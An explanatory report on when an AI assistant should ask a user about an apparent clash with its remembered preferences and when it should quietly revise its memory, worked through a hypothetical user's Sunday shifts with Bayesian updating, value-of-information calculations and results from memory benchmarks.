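# When an AI assistant should raise an apparent mismatch with a user's values, and when it should quietly update its model of the user

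## What is a perceived mismatch, and what can the assistant do about it?

AI assistants increasingly remember their users. An assistant may have learned in earlier conversations that a user is vegetarian, lives near San Francisco or dislikes long emails, and it adapts its answers accordingly. Its *user model* is what it believes about a user's values, preferences and circumstances, whether it stored those beliefs earlier or infers them in the moment. User models are incomplete and people change, so sooner or later there will be a *perceived mismatch*, in which a user says or does something that seems to the assistant not to fit its model. The assistant can *raise* the mismatch by telling the user about it, as a question or a remark. It can also make a *quiet update*, changing the user model without mentioning it in the conversation.

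A hypothetical user, Maya, tells her assistant in January that she keeps Sundays free for her family. In June her manager offers her a Sunday shift, and she asks the assistant to accept it. The request is clear and easy to carry out, but it is much less clear how much her January remark should count in June.

### What a user model holds, and where

*HabitusMem* (2026), a design for assistant memory, treats the user model as a set of separate beliefs. Each belief is a claim about the user's preferences, circumstances or constraints, stored with its evidence, scope and status. In the paper's running example, a user who has repeatedly turned down Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. The transcript of past orders contains only the rejections, while the user model contains an inference from them, that the user likes mid-priced layered reds and does not want Penfolds. Maya's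 entry would be only one claim, based on one sentence from January, with a scope she never specified.

Part of a user model exists only in the current conversation. The rest is in *persistent memory*, the information about a user that a system keeps between conversations. In a commercial product, this information can be spread across several places. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Information about Maya's Sundays could therefore be in a saved memory, an old chat, or a pattern in her email. She can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details.

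Users write little of this themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had donated their data. Only 4 percent followed an explicit request to remember or forget something; ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. (The count relied on trigger words such as "remember" and "note that", so it could have missed requests worded differently.) Those entries came from ChatGPT's older system of saved memories. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a newer system in which a background process reads across many conversations and rewrites the memory as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that the user went. This is a quiet update that hardly anyone would want to hear about. The date is enough to make that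 update, but not to determine what Maya wants from her Sundays.

### Values, preferences and instructions

A *value* is something a person considers important across many situations, such as time with family. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn called values "conceptions of the desirable". A *preference* is a ranking of options in a particular situation, and it may express a value or only a passing wish. An *instruction* is what the user tells the assistant to do.

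Maya's January remark expresses a value (her family) and a preference (having Sundays free rather than working them). It contains no instruction, although an assistant could easily treat it as one. Her June request is an instruction, and it implies that she prefers this shift to this free Sunday. It doesn't show whether her value has changed. She might be taking the shift to pay for a family holiday, in which case she still values her family as much as before and is serving that value in a different way.

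Memory systems tend to blur these distinctions. OpenAI counts an order never to mention a certain person again, being vegetarian, and living near San Francisco all as preferences. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, explains that an assistant reasons over a fact as evidence but applies a preference as a standing instruction, so a stored preference can gain authority that the user never gave it. In the survey's example, a liking for fast checkout builds up over many purchases until the assistant treats it as permission to buy without confirming. Maya's remark could change in the same way, from "she likes her Sundays free" to "decline Sunday work".

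A preference's *scope* is the range of situations to which it applies. For example, "Use APA for this report", from *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026), sets the citation style for one document and should not affect the next. Designers often write rules that separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. In *CarryOn* (2026), a system for robot assistants, the planner stores lasting preferences in memory and keeps temporary instructions in the current conversation. This rule is sensible and works as long as the system can tell the two apart, but Maya asked for one shift and did not say whether there would be others.

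### Where the mismatch can come from

The January entry may be wrong. Perhaps Maya was talking only about that winter, while her mother was staying with her, and the assistant dropped the time limit. Or perhaps she meant that she tries to keep Sundays free. Dash and colleagues found a case in which a user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but the user might have been choosing music for a friend. They also found that 84 percent of the entries were directly grounded in what users had said. A grounded entry can still have the wrong scope, since it can repeat Maya's words exactly and apply them to more Sundays than she meant.

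Researchers face the same problem when they try to extract preferences on purpose. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test set from real conversations. They excluded chats that were mostly translation or proofreading, because people there typically state temporary requirements, and role-play, because a character's tastes can be mistaken for the user's. A second AI model then checked whether each extracted preference went beyond what the user had expressed.

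Another possibility is that Maya has changed. Her children have grown up, or she has come to care more about her career, and the January entry is now a *stale preference*, a stored preference that no longer holds. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dynamic conflict, in which a later truth replaces an earlier one. Part of *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants use memory, covers this case, and an assistant passes by following the newer preference. Following the newest statement is right when the user has changed, but if Maya hasn't, it makes the assistant discard something true about her.

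She may well hold the value as firmly as ever and be making an exception because a colleague is ill, her family is away that weekend, or the pay is double. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) isolates this situation by keeping a preference valid and changing only the circumstances. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Offered a choice of ready-made replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the one that recommended the urn coffee. But when it wrote its own reply, it didn't make an exception to the preference, which it had recorded correctly, and told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

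An exception is a choice Maya would stand by on reflection, while a slip is one she would regret, such as saying yes because she finds it hard to refuse her manager. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers but might not endorse that habit on reflection. Slips can also recur. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes users who take up a habit, run into friction, drop it and try again without settling. If Maya's Sundays go like that, the January remark and the June request were both accurate when she made them, but the assistant can't use either to predict where she will stand in August.

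Finally, the mismatch may exist only in the assistant's interpretation. Maya may have mentioned her Sundays only as a passing fact about her schedule. An assistant whose training has given it a settled view of work and family life may still conclude that family time is among her deepest commitments and that the shift betrays it. Published classifications mostly omit this case. Tao and colleagues sort conflicts into real changes, false contradictions and preferences that hold under different conditions, and Yang and colleagues sort them by context, wavering behaviour and disagreeing sources. Both schemes cover conflicts between items in memory, and neither has a category for the assistant's own assumptions, which are probably the hardest source of mismatch for it to notice.

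Each of these stories ends in the same June sentence from Maya, so telling them apart takes further evidence.

### The responses open to the assistant

The assistant has options between asking a question and silently rewriting the entry, because it has several decisions to make: whether to accept the shift now, what to tell Maya, and what to write in the user model.

| Response | What the assistant says or does for Maya | The user model afterwards |
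|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting | "You usually keep Sundays for your family. Shall I accept this one?" | Depends on her answer |
| Act and mention the assumption | "Accepted. I've treated it as a one-off, so your other Sundays stay free." | Sundays free, with one exception |
| Use the new information only for this task | Accepts the shift and confirms it, with no word about Sundays in general | Unchanged |
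| Update with a visible record | Accepts the shift; her memory page now reads "Available some Sundays (changed in June)" | Changed, and she can find and reverse the change |
| Update with no record | Accepts the shift; in July it offers her manager two more Sundays | Changed, and she cannot see that it has |
| Wait for more evidence | Accepts the shift and keeps a private note: "Sundays may have changed; check if this happens again" | January entry stands, with a doubt attached |

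Asking first is the only option that delays the task. Mentioning the assumption also raises the mismatch, but it leaves Maya to object if the assumption is wrong, and it suits actions that she can undo. If the manager treats an acceptance as final, telling Maya "I've treated it as a one-off" is too late to keep that Sunday free, though it still protects her other Sundays.

An update is quiet if the assistant doesn't mention it in the conversation, even if it leaves a visible record. Maya can discover the change from that record, but only if she opens the memory page and the page shows it.

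In June, Maya can't tell whether the assistant is using the information once or waiting for more evidence, but the difference matters later. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ignoring or rejecting a claim from deferring it. All three leave the system's accepted facts unchanged, but only deferring keeps the claim on file as pending. If Maya asks for another Sunday shift in July, an assistant that discarded the June request will treat the mismatch as new, while one that kept it pending will have two requests to consider and a better reason to ask her about them.

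Other researchers have listed similar options for related problems. Yang and colleagues let their system commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, verify, defer, or propose a trial that the user can reverse. They instruct it to take the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would be more serious. A reversible trial for Maya might mean accepting the shift on condition that she can hand it back by Friday. Li and colleagues use a shorter list (keep the information, use it once, check an outside source, or ask the user). Their reason for separating the last two also applies to Maya, since an outside source can confirm a restaurant's opening hours, but she is the authority on what she meant by "Sundays".

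### What failures look like to users

Some of the best evidence on how these failures appear in practice comes from before most assistants had memory. Early in 2024, a European public employment service launched a career-advice chatbot built on ChatGPT. For *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), Motnikar, Baum and colleagues obtained the logs of its 16,908 sessions from February and March 2024. They narrowed these to 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as a health problem, migrant status or money trouble, and coded the chatbot's 593 replies. They found 32 types of value misalignment across nine values.

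The "values" in that count are qualities of a good conversation, such as courtesy, clarity and attentiveness, rather than things a particular user cares about. Still, several of the 32 types stem from a bad model of the user. One user told the chatbot that they no longer wanted to work as a teacher, and it suggested that they become one. Another said that informatics did not interest them, and it suggested studying informatics. A third expressed an interest in nursing, and the chatbot assumed that the user was a woman.

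In the nursing case, the assistant made an assumption that nothing in the user's words supported. The teaching and informatics cases are odder, because the users had stated their preferences and the chatbot neither asked about them nor adjusted to them. It apparently never detected a mismatch. To the user, this looks like not being listened to. Motnikar and colleagues filed the teaching case under attentiveness, the value with the most failures, at about 26 percent of the coded replies. That figure comes from a sample chosen for its sensitive conversations and a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, a model long since surpassed. The researchers also judged the harms themselves, without interviewing the job seekers. The study is therefore better evidence of the forms such failures take than of how common they are now.

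A companion app failed in the opposite way. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One user had asked for something iced on a hot day, and the companion gave a reminder not to have anything cold. Unlike the career chatbot, it both remembered an earlier preference and raised the clash. The user said, "He does not respect my current choice."

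## Has the assistant misread the user, or has the user changed?

Maya's request for a Sunday shift has three main explanations: she still holds the value she expressed in January, she has changed since, or the assistant misread her from the start.

*Bayesian updating* is the standard method for revising the probabilities of competing explanations as evidence comes in. The assistant starts with a probability for each explanation, called the *prior*. It multiplies each prior by a *likelihood*, the probability of the new evidence if that explanation were true. Then it rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

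### Maya's shifts in numbers

Suppose the assistant assigns a prior probability of 0.70 to Maya still wanting to keep Sundays for her family, and 0.15 each to her having changed and to the assistant having misread her from the start. The chance that she asks for a shift on a given Sunday is 0.1 if she still wants to keep Sundays for her family, and 0.6 in either of the other cases. These numbers are only illustrative.

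| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a shift | Prior × likelihood | After one shift | After three independent shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still holds the value | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 28% | about 1% |
| Changed | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 36% | about 49% |
| Misread from the start | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 36% | about 49% |

A single request lowers the probability that Maya still holds the value from 70 percent to 28. The size of the drop depends mostly on the 0.1, the assistant's estimate of how often people who hold a value make exceptions to it. If that estimate were 0.3, the probability would fall only to 54 percent, and "still holds the value" would remain the most likely explanation. An assistant that treats values as rules without exceptions will therefore keep concluding that its users have changed.

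The last column assumes that the three shifts are independent, meaning that none of them helps to predict the others. Suppose instead that Maya's workplace is short of staff in June and her manager has asked everyone to cover three Sundays. Once she has agreed to the first, the other two are nearly certain whatever she values, so they aren't evidence for one explanation over another. The three shifts then count as one, and "still holds the value" stays at 28 percent instead of falling to 1. If the assistant knows about the shortage, it should also raise the likelihood of an exception, because people who love their Sundays also help out in a crisis. With that likelihood at 0.5, "still holds the value" falls only from 70 percent to 66.

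More shifts won't help the assistant tell whether the user has changed or was misread from the start. The two explanations started out equally probable, and because each shift is equally likely under both, they would still be equally probable after a hundred Sundays.

### Telling a change from a misreading

Both explanations fit the June shift, but Maya would still have been protecting her Sundays in February if she changed in May, and not if the assistant misread her in January. Suppose the record shows that she turned down a Sunday shift in February, and that the chance of this was 0.9 if she held the value then and 0.4 if she never did. Together with the June shift, this gives a 35 percent chance that she still holds the value, 45 percent that she changed and 20 percent that the assistant misread her from the start. A second refusal in March would lower the chance of a misreading to 10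 percent. The assistant can also reread the January conversation, in case it failed to record a time limit that Maya gave.

The distinction hardly matters for next Sunday's shift, because the January entry is a poor guide in both cases. It matters more for the rest of the user model. If the assistant misread Maya, its reading of similar remarks is suspect, and so is anything else it inferred from the January remark, such as that she would turn down a promotion with longer hours. If she changed, those inferences may have been sound until May. Whether the assistant should ask her which happened depends on what it would do differently with the answer.

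*HabitusMem* similarly designs its belief records to separate corrections, which change what the assistant believes happened, from changes in what the user wants now. A user can also ask the assistant to stop using a piece of information, which doesn't make the information false. A single probability that "Maya keeps Sundays free" can't distinguish these cases, so each record has a status of active, superseded or retracted.

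The same paper gives a version of Bayesian updating for users who can change. For a user with a fixed list of possible wants, it comes to this:

$$B'(v) \propto L(e \mid v) \sum_{w} C(w \to v)\, B(w)$$

$B(w)$ is the assistant's earlier belief that the user wanted $w$, and $C(w \to v)$ is the chance that the user has since moved from wanting $w$ to wanting $v$. The sum allows for change before the assistant considers any new evidence. Weighting it by $L(e \mid v)$, the likelihood of the new evidence $e$, gives the updated belief $B'(v)$. If Maya had a 3 percent chance of changing in any month, the chance that she had changed between January and June would be about 14 percent, close to the prior in the table. If she said nothing about Sundays for five years, it would be 84 percent. An old entry should therefore count for less over time even if nothing has contradicted it. How fast depends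 on the subject, since a liking for a band probably fades sooner than a commitment to one's children.

All this requires dated evidence, which a system loses when it overwrites an old preference with a new one. An assistant that replaced "keeps Sundays free" with "available on Sundays" in June, and kept nothing else, could not consult the refusal from February. *TransMem* (2026), another memory design, avoids this by storing each change of preference as a separate record that the system can retrieve alongside the facts. It had the best overall scores on two tests of personal memory, with both language models its designers tried.

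### When none of the explanations is true

The percentages in Maya's table add up to 100 because the assistant rescaled them, which it would have done even if all three explanations were wrong. *Misspecification* means that none of the explanations a system can consider is the true one. Suppose that Maya's family has moved its day together to Saturday because her daughter now plays football then. Maya accepts the Sunday shift and, in the same week, turns down a better-paid one on Saturday. That pair of choices is unlikely under all three explanations. But the final percentages depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods, so if every likelihood in the table were a hundred times smaller, the assistant would still report 28, 36 and 36 percent, with no sign that anything was wrong.

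Robotics researchers have studied this problem with people who correct a robot arm by pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that carries a cup past its user. She pushes the arm away because she wants more room. The robot doesn't represent distance from a person, but it does represent distance from the table, which the push happens to change as well. So it learns to carry cups closer to the table, which she never asked for. A robot that tracks its uncertainty makes the same mistake, because it only compares its existing explanations with each other and doesn't check whether any of them is right.

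Their method makes the robot check the push against what it knows. The robot first works out what the push changed in terms it understands, such as the height of the cup above the table. Then it calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change. Someone who wanted the cup lower would press straight down, so if the actual push went mostly sideways and took far more effort than necessary, the person was probably after something else. The robot's estimate of how well the push fits is

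$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u_H^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the gentlest sufficient one, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, seven for an arm with seven joints. If the squared effort was 10 units and 9 would have been enough, $\hat{\beta}$ is 3.5. If 2 would have been enough, it is about 0.4.

The robot uses this estimate, along with earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, to calculate the probability that the correction concerned something its model covers. It then scales its learning by that probability, from a full update for a clearly relevant push to none for a clearly irrelevant one. Learning less is right because, if the user wasn't thinking about the table, the change in the cup's height was a side effect and doesn't show how high she wants it.

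Bobu and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 12 people each. In the first, participants deliberately corrected one feature of the robot's movement, either the arm's distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. The robot did not learn from these corrections. The researchers later calculated what $\hat{\beta}$ would have been if the robot's model had included only some of these features. It was close to zero when the person had corrected a feature missing from the model, and significantly higher otherwise. Corrections to a missing feature still shifted the features that were in the model, which is how a robot can learn something the person didn't intend.

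In the second experiment, the robot learned during the task, either fully from every push or, in a more cautious version, in proportion to each push's relevance. When people corrected something outside its knowledge, the cautious robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted. When they corrected something it understood, caution did not measurably worsen the result. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot, though they did not find it significantly better at the task or at understanding them. The samples were small and the participants young. The researchers had also shown everyone the right path beforehand, so each correction had a known purpose, whereas Maya's assistant has no known answer to check its interpretations against.

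Two years later, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a whole task. They called the estimate *situational confidence*. If it is low for every explanation on the robot's list, the robot should conclude that the list is too short. They also acknowledged a basic limit. If a person wants something that isn't on the list, but a listed explanation still fits the input fairly well, the robot will mistake the discrepancy for slight noise. They expected this to happen more often as the list grows. Only much more input can expose the problem, since each correction may fit some explanation even when no single explanation fits them all.

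A robot that detects a gap in its model still has to fill it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had a robot with low confidence ask the person to teach it the missing feature by guiding its arm from places where the feature was strong to places where it was weak. In this report's terms, the robot raises the mismatch by asking.

This acknowledged limit probably matters more for language models than for robot arms. The robot had only a handful of features, so a push that didn't fit them stood out. A language model can produce a plausible explanation for nearly any request (Maya needs money, Maya is avoiding her in-laws, Maya wants a promotion), and one of them will always fit the latest evidence fairly well. An explanation that fits one request is therefore weak evidence that the assistant has understood Maya. A better test is whether the explanation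 for the June shift also predicts what she does about Saturday. If it doesn't, the assistant should update its user model less, as the cautious robot does, and treat the June shift as a single event until it knows more.

### How memory systems handle change

Memory systems for assistants rarely calculate probabilities of this kind. Even HabitusMem uses its equation only to explain the design, and a language model writes the records without computing anything. Most systems follow simpler rules about which entry to trust, and those rules can go wrong where calculating the probabilities would not.

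*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rules. One keeps everything and retrieves old and new entries together. Another follows the most recent statement. TEPA's own method files each observation under a topic and counts how often later evidence supports or contradicts it. An entry that is contradicted too often goes into an archive, where the assistant no longer uses it but an auditor can still find it. Before relying on a new entry, the fullest version also checks that it improves answers on related tasks and does no harm elsewhere. The preference test used simulated users whose wishes completely reversed for part of the run, and a separate test used facts stated outright in the conversation.

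| How the memory treats a conflict | Preferences, whole run | Preferences, during the reversal | Facts stated outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | about 68% correct | 14% | 58% |
| Last statement wins | 69% | not reported | 89% |
| Revoke old entries, validate new ones | 91% | 87% | 89% (without validation) |
| No memory at all | about 91% | 84% | not reported |

Keeping everything did far worse during the reversal than remembering nothing. Relying on the latest statement did as well as TEPA when the new fact was stated plainly, but not when the system had to infer the change from how well its answers worked. Maya's June request is the second kind of case, because she never said she had stopped caring about her Sundays.

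Over the whole run, however, TEPA was statistically indistinguishable from using no memory, so validated revocation repaired the damage that memory had done but added no further benefit. Fresh feedback in each session determined the right answer, so old knowledge was worth little in this test. Validation also needs tasks with known answers, and none exist for "Maya works Sundays now"; the assistant can only ask her or wait.

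TEPA's counting rule resembles Bayesian updating, but it doesn't account for whether observations are independent. With its default settings, one Sunday shift would leave the January entry in force, and three in a row would revoke it, even if all three came from the same staff shortage. The method also relies on filing evidence under the right topic. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled 20 percent of the topics in a related test, in which the tools that worked kept changing, success during the reversal fell from 95 percent to 78 percent. It isn't obvious whether Maya's shift belongs under Sundays, family, work or money.

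*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and two universities, applies a similar rule on a much larger scale, to 200 simulated users built from more than a million anonymised actions on social media. It treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated one as a possible change. An explicit action, such as a like, counts for one point towards a preference, and an implicit one, such as lingering on a video, counts for half a point. A lasting preference requires 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term intent, such as an interest in hotels before a trip, requires only 3, and it can expire when the trip ends. By this standard, Maya's single remark in January would not have counted as a lasting preference.

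The benchmark is a poor guide to how often people's values change. Its data cover 30 days, and while someone might tire of a topic in that time, most people need longer to rethink what matters to them. Each simulated user also combines the histories of about ten real people with similar interests, to protect their privacy, so an apparent change in one person's taste could just be a difference between two people.

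Nearly 64 percent of the recorded actions were skips. A skip may mean that the user disliked the post or was simply in a hurry, so the designers never infer a dislike from one skip, but they do infer it from many similar skips in a short window. This is sensible if each skip is a separate judgement, but skips close together are also the most likely to share a cause, such as ten minutes of impatient scrolling at a bus stop.

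Counting helps only if the system recognises a contradiction. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested memories that a later event undermines without mentioning them. In one case, a user had said that they went to sleep by 10:30 p.m. and later described a new evening job that brought them home after midnight. Their landlord then offered $100 off the rent if they would lock the courtyard gate at 10:15 every night. An assistant with ordinary memory correctly answered that the old bedtime no longer held. But when asked about the landlord's offer, it discussed safety outdoors at night and missed that the user would still be at work. The TRACE system looks for later events that could invalidate each memory, then checks each suspected pair. It advised against accepting the offer.

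TRACE failed on a case closer to Maya's. The user had preferred familiar places and predictable outings, but later described wandering through unfamiliar neighbourhoods with no list and no backup plan. A cousin then suggested a six-hour guided tour with a minute-by-minute schedule. The system retrieved both descriptions but didn't treat the later one as replacing the earlier. It affirmed the old preference, recommended repeat visits, and gave advice about the tour that still assumed the user loved routine. This is one episode, chosen to illustrate a failure, but it shows that retrieving the right evidence isn't enough. The system must also recognise that the two descriptions concern the same trait. The job made the bedtime impossible, whereas a taste for wandering only makes a taste for routine less likely, because people can have both.

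TRACE did better than the simpler memory rules on such cases. It passed all three checks (noticing the change, not being misled by a question that assumed the old state, and acting on the new one) in 39 percent of episodes with one language model and 84 percent with another, compared with 18 and 59 percent for the best simpler rule. A system that revises its memory after every session did better still on a smaller set of cases, but used about four times as much computation. TRACE had no consistent advantage when users had stated their changes outright.

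An assistant can know a user's current preferences and still fail to act on them. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents errands such as ordering food and booking travel for 56 simulated users, whose preferences appeared, disappeared and shifted between tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.50 out of 1 when it could see the full history and 0.45 when it had to rely on its own notes. Weaker models often did better with notes, and 14 of the 27 configurations scored higher with them. When the researchers supplied each user's true preferences, which ruled out misreading, the Claude models still averaged only 51 out of 100. They did worst when a detail was missing and they had to ask the user or look it up, scoring 27, compared with 46 on ordinary personalised tasks.

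HabitusMem offers another hint that revision is hard to teach. Its training included 6,270 examples of updating old beliefs with new evidence. When the researchers left those examples out, answer accuracy changed by about one percentage point, up with one model and down with the other.

### How well people do

People also misread those they know best. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where relatives and other surrogates decide for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which surrogates predicted the treatments a patient would want in hypothetical situations. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A year later, the same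 researchers estimated that a rule based on what most people want in each situation would be about as accurate as the surrogates.

Predicting whether someone would want a ventilator is harder than predicting how they want to spend their Sundays, since few people have faced the choice and relatives have seldom watched them make it. Maya also told the assistant about her Sundays herself. Even so, people who had known the patient for years, often for decades, were wrong in about a third of cases, so a prior of 0.15 for "misread from the start" looks low for an assistant working from one sentence. If the assistant raised that prior to 0.32 and reduced the other two in proportion, the chance that it had misread Maya all along would be 60 percent after a single Sunday shift.

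## When is a question worth the user's time?

After one Sunday shift, the assistant estimates a 28 percent chance that Maya still wants to keep Sundays for her family. That leaves considerable doubt, but the assistant should ask her only if her answer could change what it does and the improvement would be worth the interruption.

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning an answer before deciding:

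$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\, \max_{a} \mathrm{EU}(a \mid y) \;-\; \max_{a} \mathrm{EU}(a)$$

Here $q$ is a question, $y$ is a possible answer to it, and $a$ is an action. $\mathrm{EU}$ is *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The first term is the expected utility if the assistant hears the answer and then takes the best action. The second is the highest expected utility it can get by acting now. The assistant should ask only if the difference is greater than the burden of asking.

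### What Maya's answer is worth

Maya has asked the assistant to accept the June shift, but it still has to decide whether to keep its rule that her other Sundays are free of work. Suppose that wrongly dropping the rule does 10 units of harm, because the assistant might promise her manager a Sunday that her family is counting on. Wrongly keeping it does 2 units, because she would miss some shifts she would have liked. Like the probabilities, these numbers are illustrative.

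| Action | If she still holds the value (28%) | If she changed or the assistant misread her (72%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule | 10 | 0 | 2.80 |
| Keep the rule | 0 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Ask, then choose | 0 | 0 | only the cost of asking |

Without an answer, the assistant should keep the rule, even though the rule is probably wrong. A perfectly reliable answer is worth 1.44, the remaining loss it would prevent. If reading and answering the question is a burden of 0.8 for Maya, the assistant should ask.

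Now suppose that wrongly dropping the rule causes a loss of only 1, perhaps because she can easily hand back a shift she doesn't want. Dropping the rule then has an expected loss of 0.28. The answer can't be worth more than that, so updating quietly is better than asking.

Real answers are less reliable. If Maya is in a hurry or tired and her answer is right only three times in four, its value falls from 1.44 to 0.38, below the 0.8 needed to justify asking. In the low-stakes version, the value falls to zero. Even if she said she still wanted her Sundays, dropping the rule would have an expected loss of 0.54, against 0.92 for keeping it. The assistant would therefore disregard her reply, which is worse than not asking.

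Some questions aren't worth asking, even if the answer would be reliable, because every answer leads to the same action. Suppose Maya has told the assistant that the Sunday rule no longer applies. The assistant would gain nothing by asking whether she has changed or it misread her in January, because it should drop the rule either way.

### Uncertainty and value

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this way of valuing evidence in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Five years later, the engineer Ronald Howard applied it to a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or its competitors' lowest bid (reprinted in Howard, 1983). The range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest bid in advance is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs. Knowing the lowest bid lets the company choose whether to win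 the contract, whereas knowing its costs only improves its offer a little.

Howard imagined the company buying these facts from a clairvoyant. The most it would pay for a perfect answer is an upper limit on the value of any real inquiry. Likewise, no question about Maya's Sunday rule can be worth more than 1.44.

Some designers reward an assistant for reducing uncertainty, whether or not that improves the decision. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to question customers when an AI agent had trouble carrying out a retail request. They rewarded each question according to how much the answer raised the probability the model assigned to the customer's true goal. With this help, agents completed 3.7 percent more tasks and took 0.3 extra steps per task.

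That measure works well when knowing the user's goal settles what to do, as it mostly does in a shop, but it can go wrong with Maya. Asking whether she still wants her Sundays removes about 0.86 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Once she has said no, asking whether she changed or the assistant misread her removes a full bit, since the two are equally likely. The useless follow-up therefore scores higher on information gain than the useful question.

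### When to act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied expected utility to LookOut, an early software assistant that worked as an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

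Acting, asking and doing nothing each have one utility if the user wants the service and another if not. Acting is best if the user wants it and worst if not, while asking is tolerable in both cases. The option with the highest expected utility therefore depends on the probability that the user wants the service, and the best option changes at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

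For Maya's rule, with a perfectly reliable answer, the range in which a question is worthwhile is

$$\frac{c}{L_{\text{drop}}} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{L_{\text{keep}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that she still holds the value, $c$ is the cost of the question, and $L_{\text{drop}}$ and $L_{\text{keep}}$ are the costs of wrongly dropping and wrongly keeping the rule. With the costs above, the assistant should ask if $p$ is between 8 and 60 percent. At 28 percent it asks. After three independent shifts, at about 1 percent, it should drop the rule quietly. If it knows about the staff shortage, which left the probability at 66 percent, it should keep the rule and say nothing. In the version where wrongly dropping the rule costs only 1, no probability makes the question worthwhile.

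Horvitz also recognised that an unwanted action is worse when the user is absorbed in something else, and that failing to help is worse when the user is rushed. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

A good cautious option can make a question unnecessary. When the program couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Maya's assistant could similarly stop applying the Sunday rule and leave her to answer each offer herself. If the loss from doing that is 0.6 whichever explanation is true, a question can save at most 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking it.

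### Letting a language model estimate the value

LookOut dealt with one service, so its designers could list the outcomes in advance. A general assistant cannot rely on such a list. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate the missing quantities during the conversation. At each turn, the model goes through these steps:

1. It estimates the probability of each thing the user might want.
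2. It considers a few questions, each with a fixed set of answers.
3. It predicts how a user with each possible want would reply, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It revises its probabilities as if it had received each answer, and finds the best action in each case.
5. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting its cost, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

The researchers tested the method in four domains with two now-outdated models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They removed details from each request, and the model then had to guess an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 conditions, recommend a flight, or buy a product. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points, while a correct animal guess earned only 1.

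One pair of conversations shows the effect of these stakes. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information method stopped asking about the animal after eight questions, when the model was only 55 percent confident, and guessed correctly. A method that kept asking until the model was 90 percent confident needed 17 questions for the same animal. In the medical case, the 90 percent method stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information method asked 13 and reached the right one.

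The overall results are less clear than the abstract suggests. Dong and colleagues report there that their method gained up to 1.36 points over the best alternative when the penalty for asking questions was high. In the text, they highlight a gap of 2.65 points (14.14 against 11.49), but it comes from a different model and a different question penalty. The larger gap also compares the method only with confidence thresholds, and asking up to 20 questions every time scored higher than both. The table gives scores for animals and diagnoses combined, on a scale whose maximum works out at 20.

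| Model and cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 0.01 | 14.14 | 14.40 (up to 20 questions) | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.05 | 9.07 | 8.30 (10 questions) | +0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) | +0.34 |
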